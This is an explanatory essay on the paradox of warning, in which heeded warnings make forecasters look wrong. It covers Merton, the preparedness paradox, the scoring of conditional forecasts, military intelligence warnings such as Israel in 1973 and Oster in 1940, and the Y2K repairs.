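# The paradox of warning: when a heeded warning makes the forecaster look wrong

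## How a warning can prevent what it predicts

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Many warnings are meant to work this way, since whoever gives one usually hopes that people will act on it. But if people take precautions and nothing bad follows, it can be impossible to tell whether they averted a disaster or guarded against a danger that never existed. The paradox of warning is that the more completely a warning prevents harm, the less evidence remains that it was right.

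The biblical book of Jonah contains a very old case of a warning that prevented what it predicted. God sends the prophet Jonah to the city of Nineveh, but Jonah boards a ship going in another direction. When he eventually goes to Nineveh, he announces that it will fall in forty days. The people believe him and give up their violence, and God "did not bring on them the destruction he had threatened" (Bible Gateway, 2011). Jonah is furious. He says he ran away because he knew God was merciful and expected this. He then builds a hut east of the city and waits "to see what would happen" (*Jonah*, United States Conference of Catholic Bishops translation). Readers have long suspected that he also minded looking like a false prophet, though in his prayer he complains only of God's mercy.

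Jonah's announcement had no "unless" in it, so it was false as a flat prediction. It was still true as a warning about what awaited an unrepentant city, and readers know this because the narrator tells them the threat was real. Outside stories, there is no narrator to tell people what would have happened if they had acted differently.

### Merton's account

The sociologist Robert K. Merton set out the modern form of the problem in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He argued that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation it describes, so the forecaster can no longer assume that other things will stay equal. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer and fewer hands while the mass of workers grew more miserable. Socialists spread this message through the nineteenth century. Partly as a result, workers organised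 and bargained collectively, which slowed the developments Marx had predicted.

Marx's prediction is a good but awkward example. A defender of Marx can say that the unions prevented what he predicted, while a critic can say that wages would have risen anyway as industry grew more productive, and that the theory was wrong. Merton's mechanism makes the defender's explanation possible, but doesn't show that it is correct.

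Twelve years later, Merton (1948) discussed the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and mentioned this one only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". His main example was a solvent bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so ruin it. Merton observed that the prophet will then cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start. A self-defeating prophecy misleads people in the opposite way, because a forecaster who was right about the danger has to explain why nothing happened.

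Merton confined both effects to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. For many natural hazards, a forecast can change the harm to people but not the physical event. A hurricane forecast does not affect the storm, but it can prompt people to evacuate the coast, so the paradox applies to predictions of deaths but not of wind speed.

### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

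The preparedness paradox is the mistake of judging a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. In 2022, for instance, the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people had stopped talking about acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. By then, governments had restricted the pollution that caused both.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its current meaning. In the record of a congressional hearing in July 1949, General Omar Bradley used it to describe how a country needed military readiness but could bankrupt itself paying for it. That problem would exist even if everyone could see exactly which wars the army had prevented. The current meaning became common during the Covid-19 pandemic.

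The paradox of warning is easy to confuse with two related problems. The first is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing later warnings because earlier ones seemed false. This can follow from the paradox, but it follows just as readily from real false alarms, meaning warnings of dangers that would not have materialised even if nobody had acted. The second is a correct warning that goes unheeded. In that case the disaster happens and makes it clear that the forecaster was right, but too late to be of use.

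In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk because the high-risk group is so small. Older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, yet most children with the condition have younger mothers, at least where most women give birth young. Rose's paradox concerns where cases come from and has no bearing on whether a forecast was right. People began confusing it with the paradox of warning in 2020, when the German virologist Christian Drosten, among others, used "prevention paradox" for the public's doubts about lockdowns after hospitals had coped.

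### What a quiet outcome does to belief

A quiet outcome is one in which the predicted disaster does not happen, for whatever reason. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on what people did beforehand, and a small calculation shows the size of the effect.

Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, the chance of disaster is 80% when nobody prepares and 8% when people do. If it is not real, no disaster follows, whether or not people prepare.

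If nobody prepares and nothing happens, either the danger was real and people were lucky, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or it was never real, which has probability 0.50. The real danger accounts for 0.10 out of a total of 0.60, so belief in it should fall from 50% to about 17%. If people prepare and nothing happens, a quiet outcome was much more likely even if the danger was real, and the probability of both together is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. The real danger then accounts for 0.46 out of 0.96, so belief in it should fall only to about 48%.

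Someone who sees people prepare, sees nothing happen and lowers their confidence in the warning to 17% is making the error behind the preparedness paradox, which is calculating as if nobody had prepared.

The calculation depends heavily on the 8%, which assumes that preparation works. A quiet outcome alone cannot establish that. Suppose people prepared, but there is an even chance that the measures were useless and left the risk from a real danger at 80%. The chance of a quiet outcome given a real danger is then the average of 92% and 20%, or 56%, and belief should fall to about 36%.

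| Before the quiet outcome | Chance of quiet if the danger is real | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepared | 20% | 17% |
| People prepared, with even odds that the measures were useless | 56% | 36% |
| People prepared, and the measures cut the risk to 8% | 92% | 48% |
| People prepared, and the measures were perfect | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows the paradox of warning in its pure form. After a perfect defence, people's belief stays exactly where it began. To learn more, they need other evidence, such as tests of the measures or results from a comparable place that took none.

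A forecaster who raises a false alarm can also claim that the warning prevented a disaster. Suppose 100 forecasters each issue a warning and people heed them all. Fifty of the warnings concern real dangers, and four of these still end in disaster, so events clearly vindicate only those four forecasters. The other 46 end quietly, as do all 50 false alarms. All 96 of the remaining forecasters can tell the public that nothing happened because people listened, but 50 of them are wrong.

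The paradox does not strengthen a weak case, though. If the danger had a 1% chance of being real at the outset, that chance is about 0.9% after the same preparation and a quiet outcome. A forecaster who appeals to the paradox can therefore ask people not to lower their opinion much, but not to raise it.

### Scoring the forecaster

The same numbers cause problems for anyone who scores forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

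Before anyone prepares, the overall chance of disaster is half of 80%, so an honest forecaster says "40% if nothing is done". A sceptic says 0%. People prepare, and nothing happens. If the scorekeeper ignores the forecaster's "if", the forecaster's squared error is 0.16 and the sceptic's is zero. The sceptic would also score better over many cases. Preparation lowers the chance of disaster to 4%, and at that rate the forecaster's average error is about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for the sceptic.

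The obvious fix is to score the warning as a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if people take, or do not take, some action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which such a forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the actions that people might actually take once they have heard it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that they will not take. After a successful warning, "40% if nothing is done" is entirely counterfactual. Its condition was never met, so it should not be scored. If the sceptic's 0% was also a claim about doing nothing, it is untested too and loses its perfect score.

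The forecaster could add "and 4% if people prepare", which can be checked against events, but only weakly. If 4% is correct, that forecast would have an average squared error of 0.0384 over many cases, and the sceptic's 0% would have one of 0.0400. That difference is too small to detect from a handful of disasters that did not happen.

A worse problem is that forecasters can exaggerate without penalty in the untested half. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. This holds even for "proper" scoring rules, which reward honesty in ordinary forecasting. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict. She announces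 a terrible jam there, every driver takes the other road, and she scores well on the road she can predict.

Suppose a forecaster is scored only on her forecast for the course people take, and she believes the chance of disaster is 4% if they prepare and 40% if they do not. If she reports those figures honestly, her expected squared error is about 0.04 if people prepare and 0.24 if they do not. She therefore gains by announcing "95% if nothing is done", because a frightening figure makes people more likely to prepare, and if they do, nobody will ever check it. This is not evidence that any particular forecaster exaggerates, but a good record on forecasts that were tested is little evidence that the frightening ones were accurate.

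Boeken and colleagues proved that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule avoids this difficulty. One of their alternatives estimates the forecaster's error from repeated outcomes, and needs at least two for every action that people take. Another, from earlier work, requires that every action have some chance of happening and that the scorekeeper know or estimate that chance. Both suit a website that makes thousands of predictions a day, but not a warning about a single possible catastrophe, which gives the scorekeeper only one action and one outcome. Boeken and colleagues also consider paying the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the person who takes it. That removes the motive to frighten people into a bad choice, but by itself it lets several inaccurate forecasts earn the top payment.

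### When a public forecast can still be accurate

If a forecaster has to announce a single number with no conditions attached, her audience's reaction may make it wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this reason, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) partly answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, using the example of a market price, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper the same year, using election polls.

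Their idea was to look for a forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it, rather than ask what would happen without the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) gives the core of the argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the public prediction and R(P) the result once people have responded to it. The prediction is accurate if R(P) = P. Such a "fixed point" must exist if R is bounded and continuous, meaning that results stay within limits and a small change in the prediction never makes them jump.

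In the running example, suppose the risk falls smoothly as the announced probability f rises, according to the rule 0.40 − 0.36f. An announcement of zero leaves the risk at 40%, and an announcement of 100% lowers it to 4%. If a forecaster announces 40%, the risk if nobody acts, her announcement cuts the risk to about 26%. If she then announces 26%, people relax and the risk climbs to about 31%. Announcing 31% brings it to about 29%. Her announcements are approaching the solution of f = 0.40 − 0.36f, which is 0.40 / 1.36, or about 29%, where the announced probability matches the resulting risk.

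So even when one forecast defeats itself, another may be accurate. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most such cases at least one correct public prediction exists in principle. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

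Finding the number is also much harder than proving that it exists. The forecaster must know the whole response R, including how far people will believe her, and Palacio-Vera points out that she may never learn it. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each failed forecast. An accurate forecast is possible without knowing R if enough of them tend to do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. But this takes repeated rounds, which a forecaster warning of a single catastrophe does not get.

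An accurate forecast can leave the city at greater risk than an inaccurate one. At 29%, the forecast is exactly right, but the risk is still 29%. Had she announced 100%, she would have been badly wrong, but the risk would have been 4%. A forecaster who cares about the city would therefore announce a higher number than one who cares about her record. Jonah's quarrel with God is roughly about this conflict between being right and sparing the city.

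The proof also fails when the response jumps, as it often does with warnings. A government, for example, either closes the schools or leaves them open. Suppose people act only if the announced risk is at least 20%, and acting cuts the risk from 40% to 4%. Any announcement of 20% or more is then too high, because the risk falls to 4%, and any lower announcement is too low, because the risk stays at 40%, so no number is accurate. A large population may respond smoothly enough for the 1954 result to apply if people's thresholds differ, but a single decision-maker with a fixed threshold will not.

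Perdomo shows that even here a forecaster can be right on average if she picks her announcement at random. In this example, she would announce 20% five times in nine and slightly under 20% the other four times. The average risk would then be 20%, in line with her announcements. This would be an odd way to serve the public, because chance would decide whether people protected themselves. Perdomo similarly criticizes his own construction because such forecasts can match outcomes on average without explaining any of the variation in them.

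A conditional forecast is the more sensible solution. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Every plain forecast is wrong in this case, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct and stays correct after officials read it. This requires that the announcement affect the outcome only through the action the forecast names. If a warning also sets off a panic that causes its own damage, the forecaster has to include the panic among her conditions. When the requirement is met, "40% if nobody acts, 4% if people do" is accurate on both sides of the 20% trigger, though once people have acted, only the 4% can be checked against what happened.

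## Military intelligence: warnings of attacks that do not come

Cynthia Grabo worked for three decades as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. For most of that time she served the Watch Committee, an interagency group that met weekly to judge whether a hostile state was preparing to attack. Her *Warning Intelligence* (1987) explains that the public knows about Pearl Harbor but not about her profession's successes because "a non-event attracts no attention" and analysts can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

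Grabo's textbook *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she wrote as a classified manual in the early 1970s, makes a stronger claim. It describes a warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late". That is true when an attack bears the warning out, but if no attack comes, nobody may ever find out whether the warning was right.

### From the first signs to a quiet border

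Warning analysts work from a list of steps that an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving units forward and requisitioning transport. When enough of these steps occur, the analysts warn their government. They aim for strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving, and mainly helps commanders in the field.

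If leaders believe a warning and mobilise, the enemy can usually see this and knows it has lost the advantage of surprise. It may cancel the attack or wait until the defenders go home. It may also never have planned an attack, and its troop movements may have been an exercise or a bluff. In each case the defender sees no attack, and cannot tell from that whether the mobilisation deterred one or answered a false alarm.

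A warning of attack can be a self-defeating prophecy. The historian Avi Shlaim argued in a 1976 article that if an attacker cancels because he has lost surprise, the intelligence service's success takes the form of a false prediction, which then discredits the service. The political scientist Richard Betts quoted Shlaim's remark that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures" in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), his well-known article on why intelligence fails.

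According to an essay for E-International Relations, Betts argued that nobody knows the ratio of intelligence failures to successes, because failures are distinct events that people can measure, while successes pass unnoticed. He found this reassuring, since the services might be doing better than they seemed.

The same footnote has a joke about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers came to him predicting war, and he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. At one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time. That figure would count him as right even in a year when a worrier's warning had helped to prevent a war.

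A warning can also seem more accurate than it was. Grabo pointed out that mobilising may deter an enemy who has not yet decided to attack, but may also frighten him into striking first. If war then breaks out, the analysts will appear to have foreseen it, even though their warning helped to cause it. She therefore wanted analysts to know what their own government was doing in a crisis, since they could otherwise mistake an enemy's defensive reaction for preparation to attack.

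### Israel in 1973

Israel was unusually exposed to this problem. Its army consisted mainly of reservists, so its defence depended on having enough warning to call them up. A missed warning could be disastrous, but frequent alerts were expensive because each call-up took people away from their jobs.

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. Some came from Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian who was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, also threatened war in an interview that April. But he had made the same threat in 1971 and 1972, and according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, most observers did not believe him. Israeli military intelligence also doubted that Egypt would attack, because of what Israelis later called "the concept", which the Washington Institute describes as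 the belief that Egypt could not risk starting a war it was certain to lose.

David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the danger more seriously. Israel went on a costly alert in April, and its commanders thought an attack in May was a real possibility. None came, and the analysts who had called war unlikely appeared to have been right.

Betts reported that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May than it later did in October. Elazar complained that, after apparently being wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. This is the cry-wolf effect inside a small group of professionals. Betts got this account in a personal communication from Michael Handel, an Israeli-born scholar of surprise attack, so it is weaker evidence than minutes of the meetings would be.

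On 3 October, the US Defense Intelligence Agency described the Syrian troop movements and the readiness of Egypt's forces as "coincidental", according to a Department of Defense history. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later. Israel's military intelligence department had seemed vindicated five months before the war, when no attack came. The official Israeli inquiry laid most of the blame for the mistaken estimate on the head of military intelligence and his chief of research, according to notes on Shlaim (1976), *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*.

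The evidence is mostly against the idea that Egypt intended to attack in May and changed its mind because Israel mobilised. The spring alert therefore probably did not prevent an attack, and the man Israel later punished for it was probably not right. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, credited himself with getting the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a summit in June. The historical study *We Will be Two Ismails* rejects that explanation too, on evidence that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. He might have preferred to say this even if the alert had deterred him, but his account fits the evidence about October.

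If the date was already set, the alert probably prevented nothing. The analysts were right that there would be no war in May, but wrong about the reason, which they thought was that Egypt would not risk a war it expected to lose. Elazar was wrong about May but right that Egypt was prepared to fight. The lack of war in May was evidence only that the analysts were right about the date, but it was taken as support for their theory too.

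Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that a state in doubt should mobilise even at very high cost, especially one as vulnerable as Israel. He added that it must not relax during repeated mobilisations and that it needs detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. He suggested watching troop concentrations, communications traffic, the behaviour of foreign advisers and whether several enemies were mobilising at once. These signs can help a government decide whether to act, but they are less useful for judging afterwards whether the warning was right, because an enemy who was deterred may have produced many of the same signs as one who was bluffing.

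Betts was more doubtful about preparing for the worst. He argued that a government that treats every threat as real becomes less sensitive to the threats that are. Handel's policy does less harm than a successful surprise attack, but it produces a long series of alerts with no attack, and people have to keep believing the warnings throughout.

Handel also described what James Wirtz calls his "risk paradox", which is easy to confuse with the paradox of warning. As Wirtz (2024) explains in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, a very risky attack seems so implausible that the victim does not prepare for it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. "The concept" left Israel open to such an attack. In the risk paradox, though, the victim ignores the warning and the attack comes, so it is clear afterwards who was right.

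### Attacks that are only late

An attack may also fail to come on the expected day for reasons unrelated to the warning. Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, compiled figures, cited by Grabo, on 162 operations with a planned date. About 44% were late, 5% were early and 51% went ahead on schedule. The usual causes of delay were weather and administrative problems. Germany postponed its 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times because of bad weather.

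On these figures, even a spy who had read the enemy's orders would name the wrong day about half the time. The warning itself would sometimes cause the error, because commanders have occasionally moved an attack when they thought the defender had learned the date. But this seems to account for only a small part of the total, so when a predicted attack does not come, the defender's vigilance is usually not the reason.

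From November 1939, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Hitler planned to attack in the west. Oster lost credibility because Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times, often at the last minute. When Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not alert their forces. The French ignored a firm warning from their own intelligence service the day before the attack. Only the Belgians went on general alert. Grabo's article *Strategic Warning* quotes Whaley's verdict that Oster and other superb sources had received "undeserved black marks" just before their most important reports.

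A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the Dutch began 90% sure that Oster had real access to Hitler's plans. Suppose also that an attack comes on 51% of the dates named by a source with real access, and on none of those named by a fraud. The Dutch should then be about 82% sure after one date passes without an attack, 51% after three, 20% after five, and close to 0% after twenty-nine.

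The calculation treats each postponement as a separate event, which exaggerates the damage, because one hesitation or one spell of bad weather could account for several. It also leaves out that Oster told the Dutch about the postponements as well as the dates. If he reported a postponement before the day arrived, he was predicting that no attack would come that day, and he was right when none did. If he reported it afterwards, the Dutch could not easily tell it from a fraud's excuse. So the Dutch should have judged him on whether his latest report matched what happened next, rather than on how many of his dates had passed without an attack.

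An enemy preparing an attack can also produce the cry-wolf effect on purpose. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that gave a date for the attack. Analysts gave the report of a June attack no more weight than the others. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted most or all of these reports, though she said nobody could know.

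Analysts sometimes drop a warning they still believe. In October 1969, US intelligence saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plaine des Jarres in northern Laos and forecast a major offensive. It repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to ask why nothing had happened, though the analysts still expected an attack. The analysts renewed the warning in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

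The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 surprised analysts in a similar way. At the start of the month, they had judged that Soviet forces were ready to invade. When Moscow instead reached a shaky political agreement with Prague, they began to emphasize the danger less, although the troops were still in place and growing stronger.

Grabo advised analysts to forecast whether an attack was probable and avoid saying exactly when. This protects an honest analyst when weather delays an attack, but it also protects a bad one, because a warning without a date can't be refuted by any number of quiet months. The Czechoslovak case suggests a partial remedy, which is to track the enemy's forces as well as the time elapsed. It is too early to judge the warning while those forces remain in position, because the danger has not passed. Their withdrawal at least provides an outcome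 to judge, though the reason for it may still be unknown.

### Washington's warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021, the United States warned publicly and in unusual detail that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. News reports gave 16 February 2022 as a possible date. The day passed without an invasion, and Russian officials mocked the warnings. Russia may have moved the date, or may never have chosen it.

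The next day, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged to the United Nations Security Council that some people doubted the American information because earlier intelligence had turned out to be wrong. He said that if Russia did not invade, the United States would be relieved that Russia had changed course and proved the predictions wrong, and would gladly accept any criticism.

The remark was a gracious way to accept looking foolish, but saying that Russia had "changed course" assumes that it had been on course to invade. If no invasion had come, that question would have remained open. An official whose intelligence was wrong could have said the same thing in good faith.

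The rest of the speech was more useful as evidence because Blinken listed the steps he expected before and during an attack, and observers could check the early ones even if the attack never came. He said Russia would manufacture a pretext, its leaders would hold emergency meetings, and missiles, bombs and cyberattacks would come before a ground advance on targets that included Kyiv. He also challenged Russia to say plainly that it would not invade and to send its troops back to their barracks. A staged pretext followed by a sudden withdrawal would have been some evidence that Russia had cancelled a planned attack, while a withdrawal without a pretext would have been much easier to explain as the end of a bluff.

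Russia invaded on 24 February. The warnings had been right, and everyone could see it because they had failed to prevent the war.

### Grading the warning instead of the outcome

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011) argued that critics of American intelligence were teaching it the wrong lessons. After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq they blamed them for connecting too much of it. This "accountability ping-pong", as Tetlock and Mellers called it, teaches an agency to avoid whichever mistake it made last.

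They proposed that agencies score their probability estimates over many questions, and keep those estimates separate from judgements about which mistakes would be worse. The separation matters for warnings because even an unlikely attack can be worth preparing for. Grabo thought that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. But if 10% estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of those warnings will not be followed by an attack. Anyone who judges the warnings one at a time will call the analyst an alarmist, though a long record of her estimates could show that she was accurate.

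Such a record is less useful if her government mobilises every time, because she can never test her estimates of what would happen if it did nothing. Few analysts will see enough comparable crises to build a long record anyway.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) grades a warning's analysis, communication and political reception separately, instead of calling the whole warning a success or a failure. This approach fits several of the cases above quite well. Oster's information was good and reached the Dutch, who did not act on it. In Laos the analysis proved sound, but the analysts stopped communicating it. In Israel in the spring of 1973, the warning reached the commanders and they acted, so communication and reception deserve good grades whatever Egypt intended. If Elazar's colleagues had judged him this way, they might have listened to him more in October.

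The analysis is harder to grade when no attack comes. Reviewers can read the files and judge whether the analysts used their sources carefully and considered other explanations. But careful analysts often reach opposite conclusions from the same troop movements, and the absence of an attack does not show who was right. To determine that, someone has to find out what the enemy would have done if the defender had not mobilized.

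The enemy's records can help if they become public, as the evidence about Egypt's October date does, but they are often missing or ambiguous. Grabo believed that China entered the Korean War later than expected mainly for military reasons, but admitted that she could not prove it or rule out political indecision. Sometimes even complete records would not be enough. A leader may mass his troops and wait to see whether the other side is ready before he decides. If the other side mobilises and he withdraws, he never made the decision that the analysts were trying to predict.

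## The year 2000 computer problem: averted disaster or exaggerated threat?

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in computer systems that stored years as two digits. Governments and businesses spent at least $200 billion finding and repairing it. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the money prevented a disaster. There is more evidence in this case than for an attack that never came, because engineers could test machines for the fault and some countries did far more to fix it than others.

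### The fault and its repairs

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains the fault using someone born in 1950. In 1999, a computer that stores only the last two digits of each year correctly calculates the person's age as 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, it calculates 00 − 50 = −50. It was very hard to predict whether a program would ignore that result, save it and corrupt a database, or stop working.

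In the 1960s, programmers left the century out of dates because computer memory was expensive and few expected their programs to last. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged caution about two-digit years in 1971, and in 1979 he warned that programs might fail in 2000. Most organisations did nothing until the mid-1990s.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, described the main repairs in a lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The most thorough was to store all four digits of the year, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1950 = 50. This was expensive because programmers had to convert the stored data and change every program that used it.

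A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. A program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then subtract 1950 from 2000 and again get an age of 50. But the repair works only until the window ends, after which this program would read 2020 as 1920. Many organisations bought new systems instead of making either repair.

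### Who predicted what

Engineers mostly warned of specific failures, such as a payroll program miscalculating someone's length of service or a shop's card terminal rejecting a card that expired in 2000. Anyone could check such a warning by setting a machine's clock forward.

People who predicted social collapse also assumed that many systems would fail at once, that the failures would spread through power, telephone and banking networks, and that repairs would be slow. Much of this fear concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations. There were tens of billions of these chips, and nobody knew how many depended on the date. The Christian writer Gary North expected the fault to bring down modern society, though few policymakers took him seriously.

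Some more conventional forecasters were also alarmed. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, predicted a worldwide recession and at one point put the odds at 70%. Nick Gogerty, an analyst at a London firm, forecast $1.1 trillion in damage, according to Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost US$1.1 trillion*. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on Y2K, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In February 1999, his committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* nevertheless called Y2K a "worldwide collective crisis".

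By the end of 1999, most official forecasts were reassuring. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, predicted no more than a "transient" effect on American growth. The consultancy Gartner, which had issued warnings for years, said in August that the date would probably pass "somewhat unnoticed". John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K coordinator, told Congress in November that the main power, telephone, financial and transport networks would handle the date change.

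These were forecasts of what would happen after the repairs, and for the United States they were right. Koskinen's forecast of what would have happened without the repairs was much more frightening. In January 2000 he told the US government's Office of International Information Programs that if everyone had stopped work on them two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end" (*What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). He said stock exchanges would have stayed shut and payroll systems would have stopped. The repairs continued, so that forecast was never tested.

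Forecasters did worse on countries that had prepared less. In September 1999, the Senate committee said that some leading US trading partners were unlikely to avoid significant disruption. In November, the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Australia's Treasury, however, was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

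### Cost and coordination

Nobody knows what the work cost. The Senate committee collected several estimates in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and Koskinen gave another in his interview.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | none given |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
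| Gartner | $150–225 billion | none given |
| John Koskinen | about $100 billion | about $200 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none given | $500 billion |

Koskinen estimated world spending by assuming that the United States accounted for about half of it. Organisations had no common way of counting what they spent, and some of the money went on equipment they would soon have bought anyway.

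The International Y2K Cooperation Center coordinated work between countries but did not repair computers itself. It opened in February 1999 under the United Nations, with money from the World Bank. Its staff sent bulletins to officials in more than 170 countries about every ten days, helped to organise 45 conferences, and ran a website where 159 countries reported their status before and after the date change. When national coordinators first met at the United Nations in December 1998, Koskinen thought that about half of them weren't sure why they were there. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) concluded that the world's preparations had averted a crisis, though its staff were not neutral judges.

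### What failed

Many systems failed before 2000, as soon as they had to handle a later date. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". In the last days of December 1999, card terminals in British shops began rejecting valid cards because they looked four working days ahead. According to surveys that the White House's Y2K council cited, more than 70% of companies had Y2K failures before the new year, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

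The Senate committee listed hundreds of problems in the weeks after 1 January, but no serious disruption. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The committee took its examples from sources it considered reliable, but could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

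Repairs caused some of the trouble. According to Thomas, a faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process any data from some intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and it received very little for several days afterwards. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores in the north-western United States, filed for bankruptcy and partly blamed the unexpected cost of its Y2K work.

The most serious harm that Thomas describes began in January 2000, when a computer system in nine British hospitals started miscalculating the dates of birth of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The mistake came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

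### From relief to ridicule

Opinion turned within days. On 6 January, the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin was already responding in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000) to people who thought computer consultants had invented the problem. Nine days later, an Australian think tank, the Institute of Public Affairs, began using Y2K as an example of a false scare.

The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued before January 2000 that most of the Y2K work was unnecessary, but he was unimpressed by the self-described global warming sceptics who later agreed with him. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he recalled that they had mostly accepted the prevailing view until January 2000, then made Y2K a staple of their rhetoric. The quiet outcome, whatever its cause, gave them a convenient argument against other expert warnings.

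### Quiggin's comparison

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin pointed out that places that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures, which is better evidence that the threat was exaggerated than the quiet outcome itself. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most Y2K campaigners thought even that work inadequate. Many small firms and schools in richer countries did almost nothing. Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke.

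Comparing countries is the right kind of test because a country that made few repairs gives some idea of what would have happened elsewhere without them. If repairs saved the United States from disaster, a similarly computerised country that did not make them should have suffered one. Campaigners had already named the countries they expected to suffer, so Quiggin did not pick convenient examples afterwards.

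The comparison could mislead if the countries differed in other ways that protected them, or if they made more repairs than outsiders realised.

The count of failures is also unreliable. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although the Senate committee found credible news reports of failures in many of them. Japan required its institutions to report every glitch, but most other governments may have asked only for serious ones, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Senate list says that court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, and that a court in Bari lost its data for 1999. It also includes an unverified report of malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. These reports complicate Quiggin's claim but do not refute it, because embarrassed officials could hide a faulty payroll program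 but not a national power cut.

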